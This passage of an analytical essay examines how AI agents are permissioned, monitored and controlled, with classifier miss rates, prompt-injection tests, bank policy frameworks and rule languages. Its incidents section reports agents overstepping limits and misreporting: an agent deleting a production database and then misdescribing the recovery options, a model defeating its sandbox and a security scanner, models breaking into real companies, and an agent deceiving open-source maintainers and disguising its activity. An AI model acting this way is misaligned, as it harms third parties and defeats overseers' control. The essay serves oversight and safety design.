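In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the developer had consented. For example, it identified a command as a force-push but treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to run it. In other cases, it treated the developer's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission. This is a recognition gap because the rules cover the force-push, but the classifier has to decide whether a vague request meets the condition for lifting the block.

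A human assistant could make the same mistake. Told to "clean up the PR", he may assume that permission for the goal covers a method such as a force-push. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This strict rule is hard to apply because no developer lists every step she wants. If the classifier required explicit approval for each risky step, it would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

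The classifier sometimes catches such mismatches. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier stopped it.

Prohibitions stated in conversation can also be lost. If the developer tells Claude "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes until she lifts it. But the classifier relies on rereading the conversation each time, and in a long session Claude Code may drop the instruction when it condenses old messages. A written rule that refuses pushes is safer because it stays in force whatever happens to the conversation, although it catches only the forms of the command that match its text.

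OpenAI's figures from April look similar. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval of the same requests would have interrupted people 720 times.

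In a separate measurement on real requests from March, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If some of those users were clicking through without reading, a reviewer that agreed with them would score well on usability while repeating their mistakes. The approval rate therefore shows how rarely Auto-review rejects requests that users approve, but not whether it is safe.

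The safety tests used cases that were partly or wholly invented. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It did better against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. It refused 99.3% of injection cases involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads, and 90.2% when the researchers also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers attribute most of the extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block.

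OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of overreaching actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but these rates don't show that OpenAI's is better, because its test cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of invented data leaks, which suggests that synthetic cases can be easier. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their red teams (people and programs looking for weaknesses) misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands. A model hiding its intentions could also write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

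### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic also worked with two outside testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo wrote the attacks to defeat the classifier, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

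Anthropic commissioned the second evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each against several models in July 2026.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

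These results provide little evidence about auto mode's classifier, although Anthropic presents them as a success for auto mode. The Claude models resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, cutting successful attacks against OpenAI's model by more than two-thirds. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

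## Machine-checked policies for agents in banks and other firms

If a software agent pays the wrong account, the firm may never get its money back. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). SAFR describes a checkpoint that compares each action an agent proposes, such as a payment or a trading order, with rules the institution has already written. Eight companies helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa.

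SAFR isn't binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a note from another law firm, still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to shape its supervision. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that MAS is also finalising broader guidelines on AI risk, which will cover agents.

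### One payment through the checkpoint

Suppose the small firm with the invoice note replaces its assistant with an agent run by its bank. When the agent proposes to pay the printer's $900 bill, it first records the proposed action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence in what SAFR calls a governance envelope. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* describes four components that then handle the request.

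| Component | What it does | With the printer's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Checks the agent against a register before anything else happens | Confirms that this is the firm's invoice agent |
| Controls repository | Holds the rules, drawn from law, bank policy and the customer's own instructions | Supplies the owner's $500 limit and the bank's rules on fraud |
| Disposition engine | Checks the action against those rules and picks an outcome | Finds that $900 is over the limit and pauses the payment |
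| Audit log | Keeps a record that nobody can alter unnoticed | Stores the request, the rules applied and the outcome |

The engine has four possible outcomes, which SAFR calls auto-execute, observe, escalate and deny. With some invented rules, they might work like this:

| Proposed payment | Why | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $300 to the printer's usual account | Known supplier, under $500 | Execute |
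| $450 to the same account, three times the usual bill | Under $500 but out of pattern | Execute, and flag for review |
| $900 to the same account | Over $500 | Pause for a person |
| $300 to an account on a sanctions list | The bank may never pay it | Refuse |

Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors for setting these thresholds: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could hurt customers, how sensitive regulators are about it, and how unusual it is. Each institution sets its own thresholds, so two banks could treat the same $450 payment differently.

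I'd be wary of using the flag-for-review outcome for payments, because the reviewer sees the $450 payment only after the money has gone. It makes more sense for an agent that drafts a report, which someone can still correct.

Some of SAFR's controls are tests with a definite answer, such as whether $900 exceeds $500. Others check whether the agent's evidence is good enough, and those often produce a probability. If a model estimates an 85% chance that an invoice is genuine, there is still a recognition gap, because the bank has to decide whether 85% is enough.

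The agent also writes its own envelope. SAFR acknowledges that an attacker could plant instructions that make the agent invent a consistent but false account of its checks. Boksic suggests comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's traffic. His employer sells such records, but the suggestion is still sensible. Fintech News Singapore reports that firms can build SAFR into the agent or put a gateway in front of it that intercepts its outgoing requests. A gateway would at least have access to the real amount and account number, though it couldn't verify whether the agent had actually read the invoice.

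There is little evidence so far that SAFR works. According to MAS's announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), companies have applied it to payments, wealth management and client engagement, but the announcement includes no figures for bad payments stopped or good ones delayed.

### A payment that no control mentions

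If the printer offers a discount for payment in a digital currency, and none of the bank's controls mentions digital currencies, the outcome depends on the closure rule. Charltons Quantum reads SAFR as confining the agent to its written mandate, so that anything else is "structurally unavailable". That would be the restrictive form of the rule, but it is the law firm's interpretation, and each bank would have to build the restriction into its own software.

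The novelty factor would send the first digital payment to a person because it would look unusual. By the fiftieth, the factor would help much less, because digital payments would look normal even if nobody had written a rule for them.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) address this gap more explicitly in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu formerly headed the agency that supervises American national banks. The paper proposes that a bank publish a profile of each agent, listing the classes of action it may and may not take. The profile fails if the agent's credentials let it do anything outside the permitted list, so an unlisted action counts as forbidden. The list of forbidden actions is therefore not strictly necessary, although it may still be useful as a warning to whoever hands out the credentials.

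The profile also records who takes over when the agent can't continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Suggests, and takes no action | Nobody needs to, since a person does the work |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving each important one | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a listed hazard | The person, after a handover |
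| T4 | Acts without approval inside fixed limits | The system, which moves to a tested safe state and tells a person afterwards |

Hsu and colleagues see the handover as the main risk of T3. If an agent pauses halfway through a payment run, a person has to work out which suppliers it has already paid. They also treat a bank's claim about its agent's tier as false if the logs show people approving requests by reflex. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts probably approved requests this way.

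The profiles are a working draft for comment, and the paper doesn't report a trial, but its warning about shared platforms still deserves attention. At BNY, an American bank, 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal system. If such a system's standard credentials are too broad, every agent built with them has the same excess permission.

### When the agent has to ask someone

The Infocomm Media Development Authority, or IMDA, published a voluntary framework for agents in all industries in January 2026. It tells organisations to decide in advance which steps need human approval, and suggests four kinds:

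- high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data
- actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task
- anything the user has chosen to reserve, such as purchases above a set amount

A bank that read the second item strictly would refer every payment to a person for approval, including the printer's $300 bill. SAFR instead weighs reversibility against the other factors, which is more practical for a firm with thousands of small bills. But the IMDA list includes an item that is useful to the owner, who may want to approve purchases that the bank considers trivial.

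Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that IMDA's revised text, dated 20 May, adds guidance on human approval for agents that operate in places such as warehouses. IMDA also warns in the revision that several parties, including outside vendors, may share responsibility for one agent, so the firm should define each party's duties.

An approval step also needs a rule for what happens when the owner doesn't reply. According to SAFR, escalation in finance today is often just an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline. Technical guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows how to add a deadline by putting a timer on the waiting task. If the timer runs out, the request goes to a second reviewer, to management, or to a safe fallback that typically blocks the action.

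Blocking is a good default for a payment to the printer, who can wait until Monday, but a poor one for a margin call, which is a broker's demand for more collateral by a fixed time. If the money doesn't arrive, the broker may sell the customer's investments. A bank therefore shouldn't give every kind of payment the same timeout.

The approval must also cover the exact payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are tying each approval to one amount, recipient and account. Otherwise, the agent could change the account number after the owner approves $900 for the printer.

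### A complete rule in AgentSpec

SAFR specifies what a checkpoint should do but leaves the writing of the rules to the bank. AgentSpec, a small rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), shows what such rules can look like. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and an enforcement action. In roughly that layout, the owner's third instruction, not to pay unknown suppliers, becomes:

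```
rule @unknown_supplier
trigger
    pay_invoice
check
    !known_supplier
enforce
    stop
end
```

The rule is triggered when the agent is about to call its `pay_invoice` tool. It then runs a test called `known_supplier`, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the supplier isn't known, the program stops the agent before the payment goes out. Otherwise, the rule does nothing.

The rule's author can choose a different enforcement action. `user_inspection` pauses the agent and asks a person, which would suit the owner's second instruction. A rule can also run a prepared action, such as moving the bill to a holding folder, or make the model reconsider its plan. I trust the last option least because the model would be reviewing its own mistake.

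Most of the difficulty is hidden in `known_supplier`. Someone has to write that test as a small program, perhaps one that looks for the supplier's name in a list. For the merged supplier with the new name, the program will return "no". A human assistant might have noticed that the case was doubtful and rung the owner. The program returns a definite answer, so nobody notices that the recognition gap is still there.

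Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested the language on three kinds of agent. Their hand-written rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code. The rules also eliminated every hazardous action in a set of simulated household tasks and made self-driving cars obey traffic laws in every scenario tested. Checking the rules took milliseconds, a negligible delay for an agent that may spend several seconds choosing its next step.

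These results are good, but they come from benchmarks and simulations. A perfect score on a fixed set of hazards shows that someone could write rules for those hazards, but a bank can't infer from it how many hazards its own staff would think of. AgentSpec, like Claude Code's classifier, lets the agent continue when no rule is triggered.

### Choosing what happens in gaps and conflicts

Computer scientists wrote access rules long before software agents existed, and some of the older languages treat gaps and conflicts more carefully. XACML, a standard that the industry body OASIS first issued in 2003, has four possible answers to a request: "permit", "deny", "not applicable" and "indeterminate". "Not applicable" means that no rule covers the request, which is a gap. "Indeterminate" means that the system couldn't work out the answer, for example because a fact was missing, so it resembles a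 recognition gap.

Anyone writing a policy in XACML must also choose how to combine rules. Suppose one rule permits payments under $1,000 to known suppliers and another denies all payments at weekends. If a $900 bill from the printer, a known supplier, comes up for payment on a Saturday, both rules apply. If a $2,000 bill from the printer comes up on a Tuesday, neither does.

| Combining method | $900 on Saturday | $2,000 on Tuesday |
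|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Refuse | Not applicable |
| Permit overrides | Pay | Not applicable |
| First applicable rule wins | Depends on the order of the rules | Not applicable |
| Deny unless permitted | Pay | Refuse |
| Permit unless denied | Refuse | Pay |

"Deny unless permitted" is less strict than it sounds. It blocks the $2,000 bill, which no rule covers, but it allows the $900 bill despite the weekend ban, because one matching permission is enough. A cautious author has to decide separately what happens when no rule applies and what happens when rules conflict.

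Cedar, a newer language from Amazon (Cutler et al., 2024), makes both choices for the policy's author. It refuses anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. Under Cedar, both of the printer's bills would go unpaid. This design is restrictive but easy to remember, and adding a prohibition can never accidentally permit something.

Cedar treats errors less cautiously. If it can't evaluate a rule, it skips that rule and decides using the others. Suppose a rule forbids payments to suppliers in certain countries, and an invoice record has no country field. Cedar would skip the prohibition, and a general permission to pay small bills could then let the payment through. Amazon supplies a validator that checks rules in advance against a description of the data. It should catch most such mistakes, but only if the firm runs it and the description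 is accurate.

Languages designed for agents differ on the same points. The Unified Policy Architecture denies by default, while Tether has each policy declare its own default. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* treats a request for human approval that times out as a refusal. I prefer a declared default to a hidden one because the owner can read it and object. But it offers less protection against an author in a hurry, who may declare "allow" just to stop the interruptions.

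### Triggers that depend on earlier steps

All the rules so far apply to one action at a time, so an agent can get around them without meaning to. If the limit is $500, it can pay the printer's $900 bill as two payments of $450. Both payments pass because the rule checks the second without counting the first.

Finance has long had rules of this kind. An adviser who has seen one bank's confidential plans may not work for a competing bank, although either job alone would have been allowed. Brewer and Nash (1989) turned this into a computer access rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. The adviser may open any client's file at first, but opening one blocks access to the files of that client's competitors.

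The checker needs a memory to enforce such a rule. Schneider (2000) worked out the general theory in *Enforceable Security Policies*, using the example of a program that may send messages only until it reads a file. The checker has two states, "has not read" and "has read", and allows messages only in the first. *Policies on Paths* (2026) applies the idea to software agents. It defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, all its actions so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. An ordinary list of permissions is then a special case that ignores the agent's past actions.

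Schneider also showed that a checker that can only stop the program can't make it take a required action. For example, it can block a duplicate payment to the printer but can't ensure that every genuine bill is paid. For that, the firm needs a way to act, such as AgentSpec's prepared actions or a person with a list of unpaid bills.

The origin of a piece of data can matter as much as the order of events. Suppose a fraudster sends a copy of the printer's invoice with a new account number. The supplier and amount are normal, and the only suspicious fact is that the account number came from the invoice instead of the firm's supplier list. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A separate program carries out the plan, labels each piece of data with its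 source, and checks the labels against rules before using a tool. A rule could refuse any payment whose account number came from an email or an invoice.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of artificial office, travel and banking tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee seems worth the loss of seven percentage points, at least where money is involved. But when a firm's real suppliers change their accounts, somebody must update the list by hand.

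Policies that track an agent's past actions also raise the question of when to erase the record. If an agent reads one confidential file on Monday, a strict rule may stop it from emailing anyone on Friday, and after a few weeks of such restrictions the agent may be almost useless. If the record resets with each new session, the agent can read the file in one session and email it in the next. Agents that work together need a shared record, because otherwise one can read the file and another can send it.

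### From written policy to working rules

Banks already have long policies in ordinary English, and a model might be able to turn them into rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tried this with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. For the household tasks, its rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. For every 100 dangerous actions, they would catch about 71 and wrongly flag about 3 safe ones. The o1 rules also identified 87.26% of risky code and kept self-driving cars within the law in 5 of 8 scenarios.

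The rules that o1 wrote were usually right when they applied, and most of the failures were cases they didn't cover. Newer models would probably do better, but this pattern matters because a reviewer who reads the rules one by one will find each of them sensible and may never notice that some are missing. If the default is to allow an action, every case the rules don't cover goes ahead.

People find it hard to turn a policy into code too, even when the policy looks precise. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) gave 52 programmers the speed limits and the recorded speeds of a real car on an hour-long commute, and each programmer wrote a program to issue tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. They all had the same law and data, but the law doesn't specify whether a minute of speeding is one offence or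 sixty, or whether one mile an hour over the limit should count.

The limit "no more than $3,000 in any week" in the invoice note would have the same problem. Suppose the agent pays $2,500 on Sunday and tries to pay another $2,500 on Monday. Both payments pass if "week" means a calendar week starting on Monday, but the second fails if it means any seven consecutive days. A model's translation of the sentence will use one reading, and the owner may not find out which until the agent has paid out $5,000 in two days.

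Standards are harder to translate, because a program can't directly apply "pay whatever a careful owner would pay". The translator can leave the sentence out, which creates a gap, or replace it with an invented figure, which looks like the owner's decision but isn't. Having a model judge each bill keeps the meaning best, but the firm then has a model's opinion where it wanted a fixed rule.

Software can catch some translation errors. Tools for Cedar can turn two versions of a policy into logic and search for a request that one permits and the other refuses, which amounts to drawing up Alchourrón and Bulygin's table automatically. They can also find a rule that could never apply. But they only compare rules with other rules, so they can't show that the owner meant seven days. In a simpler test, the firm runs the new rules over last year's payments and shows the owner every payment they would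 have treated differently from what it did. That would reveal the two readings of "week" if last year included a Sunday and a Monday like these.

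## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 and the permissions behind them

Most software agents work under less formal rules than Cedar's, with only a few sentences in a prompt and whatever access their operators have left open. In four incidents that became public between July 2025 and August 2026, agents like these deleted a company's data, published private work, broke into real firms and tried to trick strangers into running malicious code. The operators' accounts are detailed enough to compare what each agent had permission to do with what it did.

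### A code freeze that existed only in the chat

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. In July 2025 he declared a code freeze, a temporary halt to all changes. The agent then deleted his live production database, which held real records.

Lemkin's instructions were clear. SFist (2025) reports that the agent admitted disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". In California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, the agent also acknowledges that Lemkin did not want the database changed without his permission. The freeze, the permission requirement and the directive to show changes first all applied to the deletion and didn't conflict. Lemkin was in the chat, so the agent could have asked him.

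But those instructions existed only as text. The agent was able to delete the production database regardless of what Lemkin had typed, so a fourth sentence forbidding deletion would probably have made no difference.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whenever asked for one. Its account of the damage was certainly unreliable. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it anyway. A principal who relies on the delegate to describe the remaining options may give up on one that works.

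Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode. Tom's Hardware also reports that a code freeze should hold in future. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes, because an agent confined to a development copy can't destroy production records even if it ignores every instruction.

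### Slack only

A year later, an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods broke an instruction about where to post its results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model was attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed the contest's rules and submitted them as a pull request on GitHub, where anyone could read them.

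This conflict should have been easier to settle than the one over the stranger's $900 invoice, because the two instructions came from different sources. The contest's organisers wrote their instructions for every entrant and had no authority over what OpenAI published. A sentence such as "My instructions outrank anything you read while working" would have settled the conflict in principle.

The sandbox's block on GitHub access was a second warning to the model. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had hit the same block and given up on the GitHub step. In another task, the new model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and a security scanner stopped its first attempt. It then bypassed the scanner and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so. A priority rule would not have helped there, because the model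 had already recognised the obstacle and chosen to get around it.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already seen the new method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

The company paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue, so escalation doesn't depend on the agent asking the user.

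When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though the company gave no figures. It judged the missed actions to be low-severity. That rating seems too low for at least one of them, a command that would have stopped every process the model could stop on that machine, but timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. The monitor still leaves the final decision to a user, who may approve without reading.

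### "No internet access"

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A partner company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure their full ability.

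Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that each model received a fictional scenario and was told in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

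The prompt therefore contained a false statement where a rule was needed. "You have no internet access" doesn't forbid anything. The owner of the small firm would have made the same mistake if she had written "We have no unknown suppliers" instead of "Do not pay unknown suppliers". An assistant who believed her might mistake a stranger's bill for a genuine one.

The three models went wrong in different ways:

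- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It noted that the website was real but treated it as part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security firm's database.
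- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for alternatives, broke into an unrelated company's systems, and stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic at first described all this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In a later assessment, it revised that view and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also accepted that it should not have made strong claims, based on what the models wrote, about what they believed.

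The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now. When Anthropic's researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

The later assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task with the command for doing so, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the testing software. It tried to give up seven more times, then found and entered a machine belonging to a third party. This model had recognised that it couldn't do the job, but nobody was there to respond when it tried to hand the job back.

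The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the original three incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months. The fourth incident went undetected for about seven months.

### Open internet at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the last week of July. It was testing seven models on two simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. This time the agents were deliberately given internet access so that they could download tools. As in Anthropic's tests, the developers' cyber filters were off.

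The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. It gives figures for the two models involved, and readers can calculate the remaining figures by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing a single plan, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

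That agent found an open-source project on GitHub and tried to insert malicious code into it. It appears to have mistakenly connected the project with its task, according to a diagram from the institute's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). It invented people to vouch for the code. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. The project's maintainer refused the change, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

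The institute had not told the agents to limit their use of the internet or to avoid deceiving people. It said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) argues from the published prompt that the models found loopholes but broke no rules. A reader's comment under his post quotes a line from the prompt, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The agents therefore had an instruction to keep trying when they were stuck.

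Schneier is probably right about the wording. The agents had permission to use the internet, and no closure rule limited that permission to downloading tools. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation. One agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, which is odd for a delegate that thinks it is acting within its authority.

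The agent may have seen the concealment as part of the game. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. The institute isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### Sorting the failures by cause

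Most of these incidents had more than one cause. The table gives the one that seems to have mattered most.

| Incident | Main cause | Would a fuller document have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | A rule stated but not enforced | No, since three instructions already covered the case |
| OpenAI's GitHub post | A rule stated but weakly enforced, with a conflicting rule elsewhere | Perhaps, until the model decided to defeat the sandbox |
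| Opus 4.7 | No rule on which systems were in scope | Probably |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | A trigger not recognised, since the model explained away signs that the internet was real | Partly |
| Research model | Nobody to ask, and no default for a missing target | Probably |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Nobody to ask, because the stop command was broken | Probably not, unless someone also repaired the command |
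| AI Security Institute | No rule on how to use the internet | Partly, since some agents overstepped even with a solvable task |

In at least four of the seven cases, the agent overstepped after it failed to make progress by permitted means or those means were no longer available. An author who assumes the delegate will succeed will miss these cases. The invoice note has the same weakness, because it covers paying, asking and refusing but not what to do if the bank's website is down. A human assistant would probably go home and try again in the morning, but these agents kept working for many hours.

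### Testing the missing sentence

Anthropic's researchers tested some of these judgements directly by changing the text of the incident records at a chosen point and rerunning the model from there many times.

| Model | Text added to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Kept engaging with the real company's site in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
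| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | Permission to end a broken task, with a reason and without penalty | Gave up in 100% of reruns, within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of scope, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
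| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |

For Opus 4.7, the missing sentence was about permission. More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already knew it was real and assumed the company had agreed to take part. When asked whether it had authorisation, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had none. It might therefore be worth requiring an agent to name the source of its authority before it accesses a new target, though Anthropic didn't test that as a standing rule.

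The research model needed a default action for an impossible task. Permission to give up worked best early on. Later, after the model had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to solve with better drafting. A model that mostly disregards a reminder after three turns may not follow an instruction given at the start of a session with nearly 1,900 actions. But the researchers inserted their reminder when the attack was already under way, and the same instruction at the start might have kept the model from beginning it.

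Anthropic's simulated tests suggest that stating a limit in advance often doesn't stop an agent from exceeding it. The company built capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the scope stated in the instructions. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. But in a real incident, the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also continued after noting that their conduct was out of scope.

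### New prompts and new barriers

Anthropic worked on containment and monitoring first. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models while it built a classifier to detect attempts to leave the test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's and its partners' tests should now run without internet access by default, and somebody has to verify this before each evaluation.

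The company also required every prompt in these tests to state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Boundaries should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake. Testers should also confirm beforehand that each task has a solution, since an unsolvable task is one of the situations in which agents look for another way.

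The AI Security Institute has made similar changes. It is adding finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that tasks are solvable. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, which in effect replaces a permissive closure rule with a restrictive one. The institute noticed the July incident only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, but it then shut the runs down within about an hour.

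Monitors can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic tested several on the records of its three original incidents. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it relied on the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Claude Code's classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents.

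Most of this evidence comes from the organisations whose systems failed. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. The AI Security Institute also plans a review with METR.

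## Choosing the default and deciding how many cases to write down

Several of the agents in these incidents kept going because their instructions had no default for a task they couldn't finish. An author can close this gap by telling the delegate to act, ask or refuse by default. The best choice depends mainly on how likely the action is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, and how good the reviewer is.

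### Act, ask or refuse

Let *p* be the chance that an unlisted action is harmful, *b* its benefit if it is harmless, and *h* the harm if it isn't. Let *c* be the loss from the time and delay of asking the reviewer, and *q* the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. Suppose for now that the reviewer always answers and never refuses a harmless action.

| Default action | Average value |
|---|---|
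| Act | (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *h* |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Ask | (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × (1 − *q*) × *h* − *c* |

Acting and asking bring the same benefit. Asking prevents harm worth *p* × *q* × *h* on average and costs *c*, so it beats acting when

*p* × *q* × *h* > *c*.

Asking must also have a higher expected value than refusing. Suppose a software agent could run a command that no rule covers. The command has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $2,000 of damage and otherwise saves $10 of work, and asking costs $2. The expected value of running it without asking is $9.90 − $20, or −$10.10.

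The two values of *q* used here are the catch rates from Anthropic's study of permission prompts, 13.6% for the human testers and 89% for the classifier. Asking the weaker reviewer is worth $9.90 − $17.28 − $2, or about −$9.40. Asking the stronger one is worth $9.90 − $2.20 − $2, or $5.70. The weaker reviewer is slightly better than no reviewer, but refusing is better than either. In this example, asking is worth more than refusing only if the reviewer catches more than about 60% of harmful actions.

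The best default also changes with the chance of harm:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11% | Act | Act |
| 0.11% to 0.5% | Act | Ask |
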